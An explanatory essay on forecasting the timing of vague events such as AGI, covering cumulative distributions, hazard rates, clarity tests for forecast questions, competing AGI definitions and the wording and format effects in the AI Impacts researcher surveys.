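# Forecasting the timing of vaguely defined events produced by poorly understood processes

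## What a timeline forecast says and why it can be unclear

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Company heads, researchers and amateur forecasters have predicted dates for its arrival that range from the next year or two to the next century. AGI is the leading example of an event that is hard to date because nobody has defined it sharply or understands well the process that would produce it. The arrival of practical fusion power is another example.

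A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date of an event, including the chance that it never happens. The probabilities are credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in claims, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow would be as willing to bet on rain as on a fair coin landing heads.

### Reading a distribution over dates

Forecasters often express a timeline forecast as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. The curve never falls, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. If the forecaster thinks the event may never happen, the curve levels off below 100%, and the gap is the probability that it never happens.

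The numbers below are invented. They stand for one person's forecast of some event, made at the start of 2027.

| Period | Chance that the event falls in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end of the period (CDF) | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2032–2036 | 18% | 28% | 20% |
| 2037–2041 | 22% | 50% | 31% |
| 2042–2046 | 15% | 65% | 30% |
| 2047–2051 | 10% | 75% | 29% |
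| 2052–2056 | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| 2057–2061 | 5% | 87% | 28% |
| 2062–2066 | 3% | 90% | 23% |
| After 2066 | 4% | 94% | |
| Never | 6% | | |

The median year, here 2041, is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The forecaster gives the event only about a 4% chance of happening in 2041 itself, so the median is not a prediction that it will happen that year.

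An 80% interval runs from the year in which the CDF reaches 10% to the year in which it reaches 90%, here from 2031 to 2066. The forecaster gives a 10% chance that the event comes sooner and a 10% chance that it comes later or never. The interval is lopsided, with ten years before the median and twenty-five after it. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares a number of AGI forecasts and repeatedly finds this shape, with an early peak and a long tail of later dates. An average date can't summarize the forecast, because the 6% chance that the event never happens has no date to average.

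The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. To get it, divide the chance for the period by whatever probability was still left when the period began. If F is the cumulative distribution, then

hazard rate = (F at the end − F at the start) / (1 − F at the start).

For 2032–2036, the hazard rate is 18 / (100 − 10), or 20%. This column shows the forecaster's beliefs about the process most clearly. The hazard rate is nearly the same for 2037–2041 and 2042–2046, so the forecaster thinks the event is about as likely in the later period, if it hasn't happened by then, as in the earlier one. The chance for the period drops from 22% to 15% because less probability remains. A rising hazard rate fits a belief that obstacles are being overcome, while a falling one fits a suspicion, after decades without the event, that something is blocking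 it.

The same arithmetic applies when time passes without the event. Suppose 2031 ends, the event has not happened, and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The forecaster removes the 10% probability assigned to the event happening by then and divides the rest by 0.9. The median year moves from 2041 to about 2043.

### Four events

A table like this can go wrong because people do not know which event it refers to, or because they do not understand the process that produces the event. Four examples show the difference between these two problems.

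As of December 2026, NASA's *Eclipses During 2027* puts the maximum of the next solar eclipse at 16:00 Universal Time on February 6, 2027, off the coast of southern Brazil. Everyone agrees on what would count as the eclipse, and astronomers know the motions of the Earth and Moon well enough that NASA (2026) publishes eclipse catalogs covering the years −1999 to 3000. The cumulative distribution for the eclipse's timing is therefore zero before that afternoon and one after it, and the median and both ends of the interval fall at the same moment.

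The next large earthquake on a given fault is just as sharply defined, since instruments record the magnitude and leave little doubt about whether it happened, but the process that produces it is poorly understood. According to the US Geological Survey's explainer *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and the agency does not expect anyone to learn how in the foreseeable future. Its scientists can, however, calculate a probability for a window of years. Where they have a record of past earthquakes, they take the average annual rate, assume that it stays constant, and calculate the chance of at least one event in the window. Where they have no record, they estimate how fast the fault slips and how many years it would need to build up enough slip for an earthquake of a given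 size. For example, a hypothetical fault that builds up 2 centimeters of slip a year and needs 4 meters would take 200 years, so the annual rate is 1 in 200, and the chance over 30 years is 1 − (199/200)^30, or about 14%.

Real estimates don't have to assume a constant rate. In September 2026 the agency put the 30-year chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at 34.3% for the Hayward–Rodgers Creek fault and 74% for the San Francisco Bay Area. ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) explains that the Bay Area figure had risen by about two points because more quiet years had passed and stress had kept building. In this forecast, the hazard rate rises the longer the area goes without a major earthquake. Spread evenly over 30 years, the Hayward–Rodgers Creek figure is roughly 1.4% a year, which helps in writing a building code but not in choosing which weekend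 to be out of town. "It could go another hundred years, it could be tomorrow," the seismologist Lucy Jones told the broadcaster.

Seismologists can do this because they can group one earthquake with others. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as in insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike any others to group. He added that people who face such a case still turn their opinion into a probability and feel toward it as they would toward any other odds. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define "deep uncertainty" more broadly, as a state in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the forces at work, the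 probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. Disagreement is enough, even if each party feels sure. Knight's uncertainty and the first two parts of deep uncertainty both describe ignorance of the process. Neither idea covers people who know what happened but still cannot say when the event took place.

The start of the Industrial Revolution is one such event. Historians can date it without predicting anything or settling what caused it, but not all of them accept the traditional date of around 1760. World History Encyclopedia's *British Industrial Revolution* attributes the disagreement to the nature of mechanization, which was long and gradual, with no single dramatic event. A historian who looks for the first highly mechanized factory might choose John Lombe's silk mill at Derby, which was running by 1721. One who looks for the rapid spread of machine spinning will choose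 the 1780s, and one who looks for fast growth in steam power and iron will choose a date after 1800. Judged by people's occupations, the change came much earlier. Leigh Shaw-Taylor, an economic historian quoted in University of Cambridge's *Nation of makers*, says Britain was already "a nation of makers" by 1700. According to City AM's *Industrial Revolution*, this claim is based on the share of male workers who produced goods, which rose from 28% to 42% between 1600 and 1700.

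Better records can shift any of these dates, and the occupational data changed historians' view of the seventeenth century. But no record can settle which date is the start. This is a vague event, meaning that its description leaves borderline cases that no further facts would settle.

AGI has both problems. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers below the cloud can sensibly plan to rope themselves together once they are inside it, and later they will all agree that they have come out above it. But the mist thickens gradually as they enter, so for quite some time there is no good answer to whether they are inside yet. Ord thinks AI has reached the first mist. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that the leading systems of the day should already count as AGI, and Ord, who would set the bar higher, accepts that this is debatable.

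There is no record of earlier AGIs from which to estimate a rate, and the process that would produce one is not as steady as the slip of a fault. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before Ord wrote, and Ord expects that another nine years could change the core technology as much again. Forecasters also disagree in ways that clearer wording would not resolve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

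### Why the two troubles compound

Forecasters cannot work out how far new evidence should move their credence in "AGI by 2035" until they define AGI. Suppose a laboratory builds a robot hand that can wire a plug and change a diaper. If AGI means AI that can do any job a person does remotely from a computer, the hand is almost irrelevant. If it means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the hand removes a real obstacle. A forecaster with a credence of 0.6 in the first event by 2035 and 0.2 in the second might respond to the news by leaving the first unchanged and raising the second to 0.3.

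How much the choice of event matters also depends on the process. If AI went from doing all remote work to doing every job within a year, the two definitions would give nearly the same date, but if the two abilities arrived thirty years apart, choosing one definition over the other would change the forecast by thirty years. A forecaster who does not understand the process therefore does not know how much a vague definition affects the forecast.

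Because forecasters may have different events in mind, it is hard to tell from their dates whether they disagree about AI progress. If one says 2030 and another says 2045, they may expect the same progress but be forecasting different events. Two forecasters may also both say 2038 while disagreeing about the pace of progress, if the one who expects faster progress has a more demanding event in mind.

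### Current dates for AGI

The four median years below appear in Forethought's essay. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. Patel is a podcaster, and Erdil co-founded the research group Epoch AI.

| Forecaster | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI that equals or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human, in any white-collar work | 2032 |
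| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

Each median is the midpoint of a probability distribution. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to some year after 2050, and Ord's runs from 3 to 100 years ahead, so each considers most of the other medians in the table plausible dates for the event he is forecasting.

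Surveys contain even wider gaps. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues report that the median in the same survey was 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

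## Turning a vague event into a question with an answer

Two survey questions that both sound like "when will machines be able to do all our work?" produced median answers 69 years apart, so forecasters need a way to check whether a question is clear before they answer it. Decision analysts, who help people choose under uncertainty, use a clarity test devised by Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named their field. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, but offers no opinions and will not guess at what people mean, could answer it without asking for an explanation.

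"Will it be hot in Madrid next Tuesday?" fails the test because the clairvoyant knows the temperature on every street at every minute, but not what counts as hot. It would pass if reworded as "Will the thermometer at Madrid airport's weather station read above 35°C at any time next Tuesday?"

"AGI by 2035" fails badly. The clairvoyant would have to ask:

- Which tasks count? Does the AI have to wire a plug, or only do what people do at a computer?
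- Which human does it have to match: a typical worker, a well-educated adult or the best expert in each field?
- How often may it fail, and how much may it cost to run?
- Must one system do everything, or can several share the work?
- Does it count if it exists only inside a laboratory?
- Does "by 2035" include 2035?

The choice between one system and several mattered in September 2026, when some people were calling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra AGI. That month OpenAI published an AI-generated proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Crediting Astra with the proof would count two systems as one, because a more capable internal model produced it and Astra only helped to formalize and check it (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026).

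A question can pass the clarity test and still be useless in practice if forecasters have no way to learn the answer. For example, a clairvoyant could say whether any company will secretly run a model that scores above 90% on a certain exam, but people outside the company might never find out. Forecasters therefore need an operational definition, which states one exact way of drawing the event's boundary (a sharpening) as conditions that people can observe.

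### What the definitions of AGI measure

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into three stages. In the first, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, deployment, people build the capability into widely used products or ways of working. In the third, the capability begins to have measurable large-scale effects, for example on productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third.

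The table arranges the main kinds of definition by stage. Most come from the same review.

| Kind of definition | Condition | Stage | What the clairvoyant would still ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | Matches a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities | Capability | Which tests? |
| Task performance | Does "most economically valuable work" at or above human level | Capability | Does "most" refer to hours, wages or job titles? |
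| Top-expert AI | Matches the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Capability | How many exceptions does "virtually" allow? |
| Autonomy | Forms and pursues complex goals without a person specifying the methods | Capability | How much direction may a person give? |
| Automated AI research | Does all or nearly all the work of developing AI | Capability | Does it count if people still choose the projects? |
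| List of tests | Passes every test on a list | Capability | Depends on the list |
| Replacement of remote workers | Does the jobs that people do from a computer | Capability or deployment | Is it enough that AI could do the jobs, or must it be doing them? |
| Economic effect | Makes the economy grow ten times as fast | Transformation | For how long, and how much of the growth is due to AI? |

Even a technical label may refer to more than one event. HLMI in the 2023 survey covers every task, but Sarma and colleagues also give an older survey's definition, which only requires machines to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

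*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure ability directly. It draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists based on a century of data about how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The paper takes ten abilities from the theory, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. It counts a system as AGI if it scores 100%, which means matching a well-educated adult on all ten. Scores rose from 27% for GPT-4 (2023) to 57% for GPT-5 (2025), which got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

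The total is a plain average, so strength in one area can offset a complete absence in another. A system with full marks on nine abilities and nothing for memory storage would score 90%, though it could not remember the next day what a colleague had taught it. Under a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, that system would score zero, and so would GPT-4 and GPT-5. The choice of method greatly affects a forecast of when a system will reach 90%, but not a forecast of AGI in this sense, because both methods give 100% only for full marks on all ten abilities.

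*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that rates definitions by how well people can judge claims under them, gives this one a high rating for breadth. The ten abilities are fixed in advance, so nobody can drop an inconvenient one after seeing the results. The paper faults the definition for not saying whether performing when prompted is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and invite assessors to use the best tests available at the time, which keeps the definition current but allows two assessors to reach different scores. They also warn that the score does not directly predict automation, so an employer who wants to know when AI will automate its accounting needs a different measure.

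### Precise questions that miss the point

Forecasters usually make a vague event precise by choosing a proxy, something measurable that they expect to arrive along with the event. A proxy can quickly stop being a reliable sign of the event. In the spring of 2026, the best AI models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the researcher François Chollet said any rapid improvement would represent real progress toward AGI. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra had scored 62.7% in a setup where it carried forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its reasoning between requests.

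So even the question "Will a model score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" fails the clarity test, because the clairvoyant would have to ask which setup counts. The near-perfect score also did not settle whether Astra was AGI. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had cautioned against treating such a result as proof.

A list of several proxies is harder to satisfy by accident, but one irrelevant item can hold up the whole list. The best-known example is on the forecasting site Metaculus. In January 2020 a member writing as Anthony opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* It requires a single system that can do four things:

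1. Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone does not settle it.
3. Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
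4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified enough to do things like explain its exam answers or report on its progress in the game.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions as met in February 2026, leaving only the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with meeting the Turing test condition, GPT-3 the pronoun condition and GPT-4 the SAT condition, but the question requires a single model to meet all four.

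Two of the three results are also open to challenge. No program ever won the Loebner silver medal, and the contest last ran in 2019, so people now have to guess what its judges would have accepted. Metaculus closed a separate question on when an AI would win the medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. The SAT result is open to challenge because companies train their models on vast amounts of web text, where old exam papers are easy to find. A model could be excellent at mathematics and still exceed the limit of ten exams in its training data. *hurtling through 2026*, a forum post that checks AI progress against a list of milestones, reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. Olympiad problems are far harder than SAT mathematics, but solving them doesn't satisfy the clause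 about training data.

Another problem with the Atari item is that its resolution date depends partly on when somebody runs the test and announces the result. Companies have little commercial reason to teach their best model an old video game.

Metaculus has a more demanding question about the first "general AI system". A copy on another forecasting site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives its first condition as a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio. The other conditions are assembling a model car from instructions, scoring well across a wide range of academic subjects and solving programming problems. Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026, and their medians had moved around:

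| When | Median for "weakly general" AI | Median for "general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The June 2026 figures come from Metaculus' list of AI questions, and the last row comes from a later version of it. Changes in the first column are hard to interpret. A forecaster might move the date because AI has improved, or because Metaculus seems more likely to accept a modern Turing test in place of the Loebner one.

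The harder question can wrongly exclude or include a system. An AI that did every remote job but could not control a robot would fail it. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a system could also pass all four tests without working independently enough to replace anyone. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that whatever satisfies the question will not deserve the name AGI. That market is tiny, and its creator decides the outcome by personal judgment, so the figure is weak evidence of what forecasters in general think.

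### Whether AGI has already arrived

During 2026 the argument over definitions became an argument over whether AGI already existed. The blogger Tree of Woe, in *Well, That Happened Fast*, quotes two early claims that it did. In January the investment firm Sequoia Capital called AI agents that can work on long tasks "functionally AGI". In February the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues wrote in *Nature* that the problem of creating AGI "has been solved". They used a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They argued that individual people have general intelligence even though no one can do everything, so it is unfair to demand more of a machine. They concluded that language models qualify by that standard.

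Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets a stricter standard by requiring AGI to have all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. He has suggested training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost no human could pass that test. Hassabis is comparing AI with the greatest achievements of human minds, while Chen and colleagues are comparing it with one ordinary mind. They could agree about everything current systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

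Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, has used a much looser standard. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, by which he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero. An app can go viral by luck, so meeting this standard is weak evidence that an AI has broad abilities.

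In September, after the release of Astra, Huang posted "AGI has arrived", this time without a definition. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society found that neither had named a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained of "no evidence and no definitions". He prefers a list of ten very different tasks that he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he had also helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, and several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

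The lack of an agreed test is becoming a practical problem as forecasts fall due. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this into a testable claim before explaining why it seems unlikely. Without a testable claim, people could disagree about whether the forecast was correct, depending on whether they were more impressed by the year's mathematical proofs or by an AI's failure at a simple errand.

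### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to look for the right definition of AGI. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that it worked and made its power plain at once. They argue that no level of AI capability will have such immediate effects, because businesses take decades to reorganize around a new technology. A definition based on economic effects would capture what people care about, but nobody could tell that AGI had arrived until long afterward. Whether AGI is defined by capability or by economic effects, the date of its arrival is of little use for planning.

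Some historical evidence supports them. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that American factories' productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. They add that software spreads much faster, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But rebuilding a company around a chatbot takes far longer than trying one, and is closer to what the factories had to do.

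The argument is weakest for AI that automates AI research. That work happens inside the companies that build the systems, so no other industry has to reorganize before the effects begin. If such a system sped up the development of its successors, the date it first worked would matter a lot, even though the companies would still need time and computing power to run experiments.

People who accept that AGI is not a single milestone can still forecast several smaller ones. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes weeks-long software projects by itself, and for the point at which AI has largely automated more than half of AI research. The first needs only slightly more precise wording to pass the clarity test, but the second needs an agreed way to measure how much of the research has been automated. *hurtling through 2026* also mixes milestones that are easy to judge with ones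 that are harder. Its Olympiad milestone has an official score, but another requires a text adventure game, with at least ten hours of play, that the writer considers as good as an existing favorite.

A list like this shows which obstacles have been overcome and which remain. But a list made up only of capabilities doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because someone planning a career or a budget also needs dates for deployment and economic effects.

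### One office job, three questions

Suppose someone wants to know when AI will be able to do an office worker's job. The clairvoyant would first ask which job, so take claims handlers, who decide what an insurer pays out. Here is one question for each stage.

1. **Capability.** Before 2030, will a large insurer publish a trial in which supervisors accept an AI system's work on 1,000 randomly chosen claims at least as often as they accept its claims handlers' work, without knowing which is which?
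2. **Deployment.** Before 2030, will an insurer that employed at least 1,000 claims handlers at the end of 2026 report that it employs fewer than 100, and that AI now does the work of the rest?
3. **Economic effect.** Before 2030, will employment in US finance, insurance and professional services fall by more than 1% in any single month?

The trial directly compares AI with people on real work, but it leaves out the parts of the job that don't come as a neat file, such as calming an angry customer or learning a new rule halfway through the week. If no insurer runs the trial and publishes the results, the answer to the question is no, however good the AI is.

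The staffing question covers the whole job, and an insurer that gets its staffing wrong pays for the mistakes. But the answer depends on more than what AI can do. A law requiring a person to sign off on each claim could keep the answer at "no" for years, and a company that had moved the work abroad might credit AI to please its investors.

Metaculus has asked the employment question, and in June 2026 its 11 forecasters gave "yes" a 6% chance. The government publishes the figures, so nobody has to trust a company's account of itself, though the fine print has to specify whether later revisions count. The question's weakness is its link to AI, since a financial crisis could produce a "yes" even if AI played no part. And if AI steadily cut employment by 0.9% a month, about a tenth of the jobs would disappear within a year and the answer would still be "no".

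A forecaster could reasonably give these questions probabilities of 70%, 25% and 6%. Someone who heard only the 70% would think claims handlers were about to lose their jobs, and someone who heard only the 6% might think AI could not do the work.

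## How far the wording of a question moves the date

The three insurance questions should get different answers because they describe different events. But wording can also move a forecast when the event stays the same, or nearly the same. The clearest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each survey randomly assigned respondents different versions of some questions, so it was also an experiment on wording.

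### Who answered, and what they were dating

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. In an earlier pilot, the group offered payment to about 1,000 people and none to another 1,000. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50.

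Because 85% of the invited researchers did not take part, the answers may not represent the field. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, and people with a first degree from Asia, who tend to expect advanced AI sooner, at 84% of the average rate. But nonresponse can't easily explain a difference between two versions of a question, because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random among the people taking the survey, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the final questions.

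In 2023, 1,714 respondents forecast the date of HLMI, which covers every task, and 774 forecast the date of FAOL, which requires only that machines "could be built" for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, gives the instructions for both questions. Respondents had to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

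Sarma and colleagues cite the gap between the two questions but use an older, weaker definition of HLMI that covers only most professions. That definition comes from *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Under it, a long gap would be unsurprising, since machines could take decades longer to master the last few professions.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

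To combine the answers, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's forecast, averages the curves, and reads off the year in which the average reaches 50%.

| Survey | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from a survey that AI Impacts did not publish until September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports that the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analyzed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

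The gap is strange because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task a claims handler does, better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what part of the job they couldn't do. So achieving HLMI should mean achieving FAOL, or very nearly. If anything, the small differences in wording make FAOL easier to reach, since FAOL requires only that the machines "could be built".

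If one event guarantees another, the second must be at least as likely as the first by any given year. The survey's curves break this rule by a wide margin. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recalculated them from the 2023 data and found that the chance of FAOL does not reach 20% until 2051, four years after the chance of HLMI reaches 50%. No respondent was inconsistent, because nobody dated both events. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the HLMI group would probably have given much later dates if AI Impacts had asked them about occupations.

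### Naming a year or naming a chance

AI Impacts also varied how people answered. Half of the respondents named the number of years until the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. Each person kept to one format throughout the survey. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
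|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

For HLMI, the two question formats gave conflicting answers. People who named a year put the 50% point 20 years away, while people who gave a chance for 20 years said 30% and reached 50% only at 40 years. The fitted curves show a similar gap, reaching 50% after 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second.

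For FAOL, the people who named years gave medians of 40 years for a 10% chance and 70 years for a 50% chance. A straight line between those points passes through about 23% at 50 years, more than twice the median of 10% that the other group gave for that date. The comparison needs the 40-year answer because a 10% chance at 50 years and a 50% chance at 70 years could both lie on one steep curve.

The same thing happens with a single, familiar job. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked other respondents for the year in which that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Asking for a chance instead of a year also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the journal article, Grace, Stewart and colleagues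 (2024) say they do not know which format is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight.

### Why the format matters

The two halves of the sample differed in how people turned a vague expectation into numbers. Both halves read the same definition, so different readings of it can't account for the format effect. Earlier questions can't readily account for it either, since they came in the same order.

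One possible explanation is anchoring, in which a number in the question pulls the answer toward itself. Someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years may take that as the sensible range and spread moderate probabilities across it. This could explain the later dates for HLMI, since the range extends well past the 20 years that other people named. Anchoring does not explain the FAOL forecasts well. That question used 10, 20 and 50 years, all sooner than the 70 years that other people named, so anchoring should have made the forecasts earlier, but they were later. Varying the years within a question would have been a cleaner test, but AI Impacts did not do this.

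The formats also differ in how well they let doubters express their views. A person who thinks full automation will probably never happen can write 0% for each period, but has no accurate answer when asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50%. Some seem to have entered enormous numbers, since the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Others may have entered a more ordinary number, such as 100, which would make forecasts in the named-year format look earlier than people's real views. This probably matters less for retail sales, where few respondents doubted that automation would come.

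A simpler explanation is that many respondents have no settled forecast and form one when asked. The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes, and only about one in ten respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their answers on different topics also fit together poorly. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but a 50% chance of HLMI, which covers every task, within 24. The three-year difference could be chance, since only about 250 people dated each task, but people with a worked-out picture of AI progress would be unlikely to expect machines to master every task before mathematics.

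Grace lists inconsistency across wordings first among the survey's serious limitations. The same formats shift the answers in the same direction year after year. Errors from random guessing would have cancelled out in samples of this size, so people must improvise their forecasts in similar ways.

### Why occupations seem so much further off than tasks

The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is larger than the effect of question format, and it appears in both formats. Among people who named a year, the median was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among people who gave the chance of each happening within 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. So neither the format nor AI Impacts' curve fitting produced the gap.

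Respondents may have pictured different events. Test interviews, in which people talked aloud as they answered, led Grace and colleagues to suspect that some respondents thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have pictured employers actually replacing people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that they expected humans to bar AI from at least one job.

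Respondents' other answers count against the idea that physical work explains the later FAOL date. When AI Impacts asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. If respondents had seen robotics as the main obstacle, plumbers and builders should have come up most often. Respondents also gave machines a 50% chance of being able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, which is sooner than their date for HLMI.

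The idea that people read FAOL in more than one way has better support. Adamczewski finds that the forecasts for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one with a chance of FAOL near zero and the other near 100%, while the HLMI forecasts don't split this way. We would expect two clusters if some people dated the technical ability and others dated the disappearance of the last human job. The clusters could also reflect a real dispute about AI, and the curve fitting exaggerates the split somewhat because many of the fitted curves are very steep.

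The questions asked before FAOL could also affect the date. The FAOL group first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Its members then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and dated that. They dated full automation after this, with the hardest job they could think of fresh in their minds. The HLMI group did not do this exercise. If the exercise explains FAOL's later date, that date might be the more carefully considered one, since people tend to overlook obstacles until they have to name them. Or the exercise might have led people to give too much weight to one hard-to-automate job.

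Another difference is that only the HLMI group was asked to assume that science continues without major disruption. This can't explain much of the gap. If fear of disruption alone lowered the chance within 20 years from 30% to 2%, respondents would have to think a disaster was about 93% likely to block the technology in that time.

The survey contains a rough check on which date fits respondents' own experience. AI Impacts asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their specialty had covered since they started working in it. If a field had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the rest would take another twenty at the same pace. The median projection calculated this way was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But one specialty can reach human level long before every task does, so a respondent could accept the 19 years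 and still reasonably expect full automation much later.

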